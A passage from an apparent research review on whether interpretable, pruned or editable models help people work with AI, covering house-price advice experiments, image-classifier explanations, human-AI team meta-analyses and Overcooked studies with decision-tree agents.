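| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People predicted the outputs of the small model with visible weights much better than those of any other version. But they did not follow its advice significantly more closely than people followed the eight-input model with hidden weights, even though all four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. They did report more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

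Simpler models did best in the comparison between the two groups that saw the weights. There, using two inputs instead of eight halved people's error in predicting the model's output, but lowered the error in their own price estimates by only $15,000, or about 1% of the average price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results.

A short model can also be hard to follow. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked people to apply sets of logical rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Adding intermediate concepts made the rules harder to apply than adding length did, and repeating terms had the least effect. A pruned network with few features might therefore still be difficult to predict if its users have to learn each feature as a new concept.

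### Missing the model's worst mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment had unusually many bathrooms. One had three bathrooms and a single bedroom in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model added $700,000 for its two extra bathrooms and so priced it far too high. People who could see the weight on bathrooms stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who could not see the weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected those who saw the weight to be better at noticing the problem.

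The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no real price. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors on it than people who used the model without seeing them. People with no model did better than both groups, although they had done worst on ordinary apartments.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured the *weight of advice*:

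|second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Again, people did not follow the small visible model significantly more than the large hidden one. But this time, seeing the model's weights did not make them worse at correcting the two bad predictions.

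Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons for the difference. One is information overload, in which a screen full of weights distracts people from the apartment itself, so they fail to notice that it is odd. People in the third experiment had studied each apartment before the weights appeared. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people made their estimates with their guess at the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who understood the model had guessed that its prediction would be high, and it was. Those who could not see the weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout.

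The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the small model, dropped the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These were their average estimates for two apartments that the model overpriced:

| Apartment | Weights shown | Weights hidden | Weights shown, with warning | Weights hidden, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
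| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights still estimated about $110,000 more for each apartment than people who did not, so anchoring on an earlier guess cannot fully explain the difference. With the warning, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. This fits the overload account but does not prove it, because the researchers did not record where people looked, and the warning might also have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted the model anyway.

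The researchers used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Readable features may therefore help people find a model's flaws even if they do not help people who use its advice.

In a small pilot study, people who had used the small visible model began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing those predictions, probably because they had learned its simple rule. This helps when the rule is better than their own judgement, but it also makes them less likely to catch the model's mistakes, because they now make the same ones.

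### Letting people choose which parts of an image count

People may get more from a model if they can change what it uses while they are deciding. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested this on photographs of birds. Their classifier finds the 50 training images most similar to a new photograph, divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and compares patches to choose a species. It sometimes relies on patches of background.

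Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions to accept or reject the classifier's answer. In one condition, they saw the answer with five similar training images and lines linking the matching patches. In the other, they could also choose which patches counted and see whether the answer changed. Each choice affected only one image and removed no feature from the classifier. Someone who excludes background patches also understands what they are removing and considers it irrelevant.

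| Photographs | Accuracy with a fixed explanation | Accuracy with a choice of patches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Classifier's first answer right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Classifier's first answer wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Choosing patches made no significant difference, though with 18 people the study could easily have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

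People seem to have treated the classifier's answer as confirmed if it stayed the same after their changes. When the classifier was wrong, they correctly rejected its original answer only 52.6% of the time if the answer stayed the same, compared with 65.4% if their changes led the classifier to the right species. The same tendency helped when the classifier was right, since they accepted its original answer 90.8% of the time if it stayed the same and 75.2% if it changed.

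Nguyen and colleagues point out that most of the birds were centred and clearly visible, so the classifier was usually already using the right part of the image. Photographs with misleading backgrounds, like those in Koh and colleagues' test of concept bottlenecks, would give people more to correct.

### Heat maps from pruned networks

Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Less Is More*, did change the network. They pruned the convolutional layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, by the usual method of removing the weights closest to zero and retraining. The pruned versions kept between a half and a thirty-second of the weights in those layers. The weights were removed only because they were small, regardless of what they did or whether people could interpret the features involved.

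Online workers completed 37,500 tasks with maps of the image regions that most influenced each version of the network. In one experiment, they saw two versions' heat maps for the same photograph and rated which was more reasonable on a scale from −2 to +2. In another, they saw only the 10% of pixels that most influenced the network and tried to name the object.

| Share of weights kept | Average rating against other versions | Objects named correctly |
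|---|---|---|
| All | −0.017 | 85.8% |
| A half | 0.007 | 86.4% |
| A quarter | −0.006 | 82.1% |
| An eighth | 0.015 | 81.2% |
| A thirty-second | Not in this experiment | 81.3% |

Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning makes a network easier to explain and heavy pruning makes it harder, but the evidence for the harm is stronger. Removing half of the weights raised the share of correctly named objects by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 2,500 answers per version. Removing more lowered the share by four to five points.

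In a preliminary study, people who had a preference chose the half-sized network's heat maps over the original's 53% of the time, and the smallest network's over the original's 47% of the time. Workers' ratings of the different versions hardly differed on a four-point range, and workers agreed with each other little more than by chance. They rated the version with an eighth of its weights highest, although its maps were the worst for naming objects.

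The effect also depended on the object. Keeping a quarter of the weights lowered the share of parachutes that people could name from 88.0% to 71.2%, while keeping an eighth raised the share for dogs from 90.0% to 97.2%. The study measured how recognisable the maps were, but it did not test how useful the network's advice was, because none of the workers used its answers to make a decision.

### Advice on unfamiliar cases

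If removing features helps mainly on out-of-distribution data, the model's advice should also be tested on such data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that most studies of human-AI teams favour the model by testing it on the same kind of data it learned from. People might contribute more when the data change and the patterns the model learned no longer hold.

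Each of the three tasks had 1,296 online participants. In one, participants predicted whether defendants in the United States would break the terms of their pretrial release, and in another, whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks learned from older defendants, and the unfamiliar cases were defendants under 25 or 26. In the third task, participants identified people's professions from the biographies in *Bias in Bios*. The model learned from longer biographies, and the unfamiliar cases were shorter ones. The table gives accuracy for people and models working separately.

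| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but no group achieved complementary performance. In the two tasks about defendants, some groups were slightly more accurate than the model, but not significantly. A person and a model with similar accuracy therefore do not necessarily perform better together than either does alone.

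Much of the narrowing came from the model getting worse. In the pretrial release task, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points, while that of unaided people fell by 5. People also showed some sign of better judgement on unfamiliar cases, since they agreed with the model's wrong answers less often in both tasks about defendants, though not in the task about biographies.

Some participants could change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography to see whether the model's prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, they found the model's help more useful than people with fixed explanations did, but they were no more accurate. They were also more likely to name age and race as important, and less likely to identify the features that most affected the model's predictions.

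People who choose by intuition which features a model keeps might delete some that are predictive. In an interview before the main experiment, for example, one participant objected that the model treated a violent charge as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may be real, because people facing serious charges have more to lose.

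Liu and colleagues never changed the model's features, so their results don't show whether pruning would improve its advice. In a direct test, which none of these experiments ran, people would prune a network. Separate groups would then get advice from the original network, the pruned version, or a control network pruned at random, on both familiar and shifted data.

### How human-AI teams usually perform

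The modest results above are typical. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each with Hedges' g, which is roughly

(team's average − average of the better partner alone) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much scores vary. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If the better partner scored 80 on some test and the standard deviation was 10, the team would score about 77.7. Compared with people alone, teams did better, with a g of 0.64. Advice therefore usually helps people, but not enough to beat the better partner.

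On average, teams beat both the person and the model working alone when people were better than the model at the task (g = 0.46). When the model was better, teams did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Many of today's models are much stronger than those in the experiments, so it has probably become more common for the person to lower the team's accuracy.

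Measuring only complementary performance, which requires the team to beat both the person and the model working alone, could therefore miss a gain in team accuracy from pruning. If pruning makes a model more accurate on shifted data, the team may also become more accurate. But the model may then become more accurate than the person, which makes it harder for the team to beat both.

Team results did not differ significantly between studies that gave people explanations and studies that didn't, which fits the apartment experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found a possible reason. Most of the studies gave people no feedback on whether their decisions were right, so people had little chance to learn when the model was reliable. Teams given explanations but no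 feedback did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). Teams given both tended to do better than that partner (g = 0.30), but this estimate is based on only 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

No study in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, people may need practice with a simpler model before its simplicity helps them. Berger and colleagues add that feedback teaches people less when it is delayed or noisy. It may also teach them little about conditions they have not yet met. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned the real prices of ten apartments during practice. Those with a model still priced the apartment with three bathrooms higher, on average, than those without a model.

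## People playing alongside agents with readable policies

People who act alongside a model have little time to work out what it will do next, so one with readable rules might be easier to work with. Researchers have tested this in Overcooked, a cooking video game in which a person and a program each control one cook.

In the main study, the agents were small decision trees whose inputs were facts people can read, such as whether a soup is ready. The researchers cut branches that could never affect what the agent did. The study therefore tests whether seeing and editing an agent's rules helps people. Neither this study nor the two others described below tests the removal of harmful features or features that nobody understands.

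### Scoring soup

In Overcooked-AI, the research version of the game, two cooks fetch ingredients, put them in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. They share a score. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used two kitchens and gave each pair 200 time steps. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks, so they must pass items to each other. In Optional Collaboration, each cook can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes are worth more.

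| Event | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an ingredient in a pot | 3 | 3 |
| Picking up a dish when it is useful | 3 | 3 |
| Collecting a soup | 5 | 5 |
| Delivering a soup | 60 | 30 for one ingredient, 50 for a mixture |

A soup with three ingredients is therefore worth 9 + 3 + 5 + 60 = 77 points in the first kitchen and 47 or 67 in the second. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, so complementary performance (a team doing better than either partner does alone) is not a useful measure.

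Paleja and colleagues also made both cooks move at the same time. In the original game, a program can score highly just by being fast, which would hide how well it coordinates.

Coordination matters because a good strategy for one partner may be useless with another. In a third kitchen, the researchers played with an agent that an earlier team had trained to work with imitations of human players. When the person used an efficient plan, passing ingredients over the middle counter, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the pair scored 0. When the person adapted to the agent's habit of fetching and carrying everything separately, the pair scored 40.

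In Optional Collaboration, the researchers wrote two simple scripts to measure how much teamwork raised the score. Pairs of scripted cooks scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients.

### Training a policy as a tree

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Paleja and colleagues trained policies in the form of decision trees. The agent starts at the top of the tree and takes one of two branches at each test of the current situation until it reaches a leaf, which gives a probability for each action. For example, a leaf might give "get an onion" a 90% probability and "get a dish" 10%.

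The trees stayed short because their inputs were 13 yes-or-no facts and their actions were whole tasks. The facts covered what each cook was holding, the state of the pots and the objects on the counters. A route planner worked out the individual steps of each task.

Ordinary decision trees are hard to train by small adjustments, because a yes-or-no test either flips or stays the same. Each test in these trees therefore starts as a smooth function:

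y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of 13 facts, w is their weights, b is a threshold, and α sets how sharply y rises from 0 to 1. A weighted mix of 13 facts is hard to read, so the method keeps only one fact per test and turns the result into a yes or no. During training, the agent follows the yes-or-no answer, but the procedure calculates the adjustments as if the answer varied smoothly between 0 and 1.

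The tree agent then played many games with a second program that stood in for the person, and training adjusted both to raise their score. An added penalty encouraged each leaf to favour a few actions. A leaf that always chose the same action would have been easier to read, but agents with such leaves scored worse in training.

### Cutting branches that can never be reached

Large trees learned better than small ones, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves, far too many for a person to follow. They then shortened them by *contextual pruning*, which removes the parts that no possible situation can reach. For example, suppose training produced this tree, in which every fact is 0 for no or 1 for yes:

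- Is "soup ready" above 0.5?
  - Yes: is "holding a dish" above 0.5?
    - Yes: collect the soup.
    - No: is "soup ready" above 0.4?
      - Yes: get a dish.
      - No: get a tomato.
  - No: is "pot full" above 1.2?
    - Yes: put down the item.
    - No: get an onion.

The agent can never get a tomato, because it reaches that test only when a soup is ready. It can never put down the item either, because no fact can exceed 1. Removing both branches and the tests above them leaves three leaves:

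- Is "soup ready" above 0.5?
  - Yes: is "holding a dish" above 0.5?
    - Yes: collect the soup.
    - No: get a dish.
  - No: get an onion.

The pruning program finds such cases by working down from the top and recording the range of values each fact can still have. Every range starts as 0 to 1. After a "yes" to the first test, the range for "soup ready" is 0.5 to 1, so the answer to a later test with a threshold of 0.4 is already known.

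Contextual pruning shortens the tree without changing what the agent does, so it makes the policy easier to read but cannot make the agent generalise or coordinate better. The pruning described in earlier sections, by contrast, changed a network's answers, for better or worse.

The trees shrank from 256 leaves to two in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration, which showed how little these agents had learned to use. A tree with two leaves contains a single test, so the Forced Coordination agent's choices depended on one of the 13 facts.

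### Fifty people and five kinds of partner

Paleja and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 18 to 32, mostly engineering students, and assigned ten to each of five groups:

| Group | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
| Self-adjusting tree | Tree | The agent trained for five minutes using the person's recent play, then the person saw the tree |
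| Visible tree | Tree | The person saw the tree, which stayed fixed |
| Hidden tree | Tree | The person saw nothing, and the tree stayed fixed |
| Neural agent | Neural network | The person saw nothing, and the network stayed fixed |

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to score as highly as possible in the last round. People with the editable tree could take as long as they liked to add or remove tests, choose different facts, and change the actions and their probabilities.

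The neural agent had learned by *fictitious co-play*, which trains an agent with varied artificial partners so that it can work with unfamiliar ones. Its 96 training partners were saved from early, middle and late stages of 32 training runs.

This agent outscored the tree agents before playing with people. With its own training partners, it averaged 403 points in Forced Coordination and 295 in Optional Collaboration, while the tree agents averaged 315 and 171 with theirs.

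The same order largely held with people. In Forced Coordination, the neural agent's group did significantly better than all four tree groups, measured by each person's best score over the four rounds. Paleja and colleagues think this is because the network had learned a better policy, since readable policies are harder to train. But a few people with the editable tree beat the neural group's best score in the third and fourth rounds.

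In Optional Collaboration, the neural agent's group again outscored the groups with self-adjusting, visible and hidden trees. The editable-tree group also outscored them, and its scores did not differ significantly from the neural group's. Editing therefore offset at least part of the tree's disadvantage in this kitchen, but groups of ten are too small to show that it offset all of it.

Scores changed over the rounds as follows:

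| Group | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | Fell after the first round, then rose in the last; no significant gain | Significant gain |
| Self-adjusting tree | No significant gain | Significant gain |
| Visible tree, hidden tree, neural agent | No significant gain | No significant gain |

The fall and recovery may mean that people needed time to learn to edit the agent, and more rounds might have produced a gain. An analysis of the last round alone was less favourable to editing. In Optional Collaboration, the editable-tree group scored significantly higher in that round than the visible-tree group, but not significantly higher than the other two tree groups.

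No group came close to the 408 points that the two scripted cooks scored by sharing ingredients. Paleja and colleagues suggest that fictitious co-play discourages sharing, because about a third of the artificial partners act at random and an agent does best with those partners by working alone.

### What the edits may have added

The neural agent differed from the readable agents in form, training partners and skill as well as readability, so its lead does not show that people coordinate better with a partner they cannot read.

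The comparison between visible and hidden trees is cleaner because only the display differed. Seeing the tree had no measurable benefit, just as seeing a model's weights did not help people use its advice in the apartment experiments.

Being able to change the tree helped, but removing parts of it may have had little to do with this. People could expand a tree to as many as 16 leaves, while the fixed agents' trees had two or three. Adding a test for whether the partner was holding a tomato, for example, let the agent respond to something new. Paleja and colleagues do not separate the effects of adding rules from those of deleting them, so the gain could have come entirely from additions.

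In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees improved more over the rounds than those who did not. Participants rated the editing tool's ease of use at 58 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. People outside engineering might find it even harder to use.

In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit their agent rated the teamwork as more fluent than people with self-adjusting or hidden trees did, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people with the neural agent.

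### A partner that announces its next task

A later study, Fernandes and Sardinha's *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), also changed only what people were told about the agent, but used a more skilful one. The agent's upper network picks a task from a list of 12, such as "place onion in pot", and its lower network carries it out. Both networks are opaque, but the chosen task can be put into words.

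Thirty-eight people played four rounds of 80 seconds each. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw the agent's current task as text, and 10 heard it spoken. The program gave an explanation only at useful moments, such as when the person was in the way, and at most once every six seconds.

People without explanations averaged 125 points and people with them averaged 114, a difference that could easily be chance. Scores rose by 9.3 points a round with explanations and 4.6 without, but this difference was not significant either. Most participants played video games regularly and may have worked out the agent's habits unaided. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier experiment in Minecraft in which short explanations helped novices, but explanations made experts perform worse.

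Spoken explanations also weakened people's sense of partnership. On a seven-point scale, people rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 when it spoke, 4.3 when it used text and 4.7 when it was silent. One likely reason is that the agent chose its task again at every time step, so it could announce one task and then do another. One participant with the text version noticed this and began to watch the agent's actions instead of its announcements. A readable statement of the agent's current task is of limited use to a teammate if the task may change a moment later.

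People can also get this kind of help with an agent whose policy is not readable. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study in which a separate network learned to predict an opaque agent's next moves in Overcooked. Showing players these predictions improved coordination.

### A tree written by a language model

If readable policies are weak because they are hard to train, producing them another way might help. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had a language model, GPT-4o, write the policy as two trees. One predicts what the partner is doing, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner seems about to deliver it, the agent can fetch onions for the next one.

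The language model then turned both trees into ordinary code, and the agent played a game with an artificial partner. If the new version scored at least as well as the previous best, it replaced the old one. The language model read a record of the game, picked out one branch that seemed to waste time, and proposed a repair. After ten rounds, the code ran without the language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result in five kitchens, with 400 time steps and 20 points per soup. The table shows scores with artificial partners that were new to the agent, averaged over both starting positions. CausalPlan is a rival method that uses a language model throughout the game.

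| Kitchen | Neural agent, fictitious co-play | CausalPlan | Tree without prediction | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 172 | 167 | 181 |
| Coordination Ring | 137 | 154 | 155 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 40 | 107 | 106 | 117 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 156 | 240 | 251 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 38 | 49 | 47 | 49 |

The full tree averaged 154 points across the five kitchens, compared with 109 for the neural agent, so a readable policy can beat an opaque one. Predicting the partner accounts for only about 9 points of the 45-point gap, since the tree without prediction averaged 145. The rest may come from the language model's grasp of the game, or from the rules and worked examples in its instructions and the hand-written program that planned the agent's routes.

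Predicting the partner also helped in tests with people. Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to the game, practised for at least five rounds and then played with each agent in both positions. The full tree had the highest average score in all five kitchens. A version for which the language model reasoned about the partner while writing the rules, but whose finished rules did not use the prediction, came second. The version without any prediction scored lowest of the three. With artificial partners, the second version did about as well as the full tree, perhaps because those partners were harder to predict than people.

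These comparisons do not separate the effect of readability from that of skill. All three versions were readable trees, so the differences between them show the value of anticipating the partner. The neural agents were opaque, but they also differed from the trees in how they learned and what information they had. Zhang and colleagues describe no volunteers who saw or edited the tree. The volunteers saw only the cook it controlled on screen, so its readability could not have helped them directly.

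Readability did help the language model, which could repair one branch without changing the others. These repairs raised average scores in four of the five kitchens. In one run in Cramped Room, the score rose from 160 to 187. The first repair was meant to stop the agent from fetching a dish for a finished soup while another pot still needed onions. But Cramped Room has only one pot, and a pot with a finished soup is already full, so that repair should never have taken effect there. The gain probably came from other changes or from chance. Anyone who reads the rules can see that crediting this repair would be a mistake. Such mistakes would be much harder to catch with a neural network.

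The trees also kept much of their performance when Zhang and colleagues moved them to a kitchen they had not been written for, while a neural agent trained by playing with copies of itself did poorly. This is the closest these studies come to testing on out-of-distribution data. The test favours readable inputs, because "soup ready" means the same in every kitchen, while the network's input was a map that changed shape. A network given the same readable facts might have transferred just as well.

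The neural agent's lead in Paleja and colleagues' study suggests that an agent limited to a few readable rules can be a weaker partner, though people may recover some of the loss by editing the agent. Zhang and colleagues' results make it less likely that readability itself causes the weakness. Their trees also used only readable facts, but they had many more rules and responded to what the partner was likely to do next.
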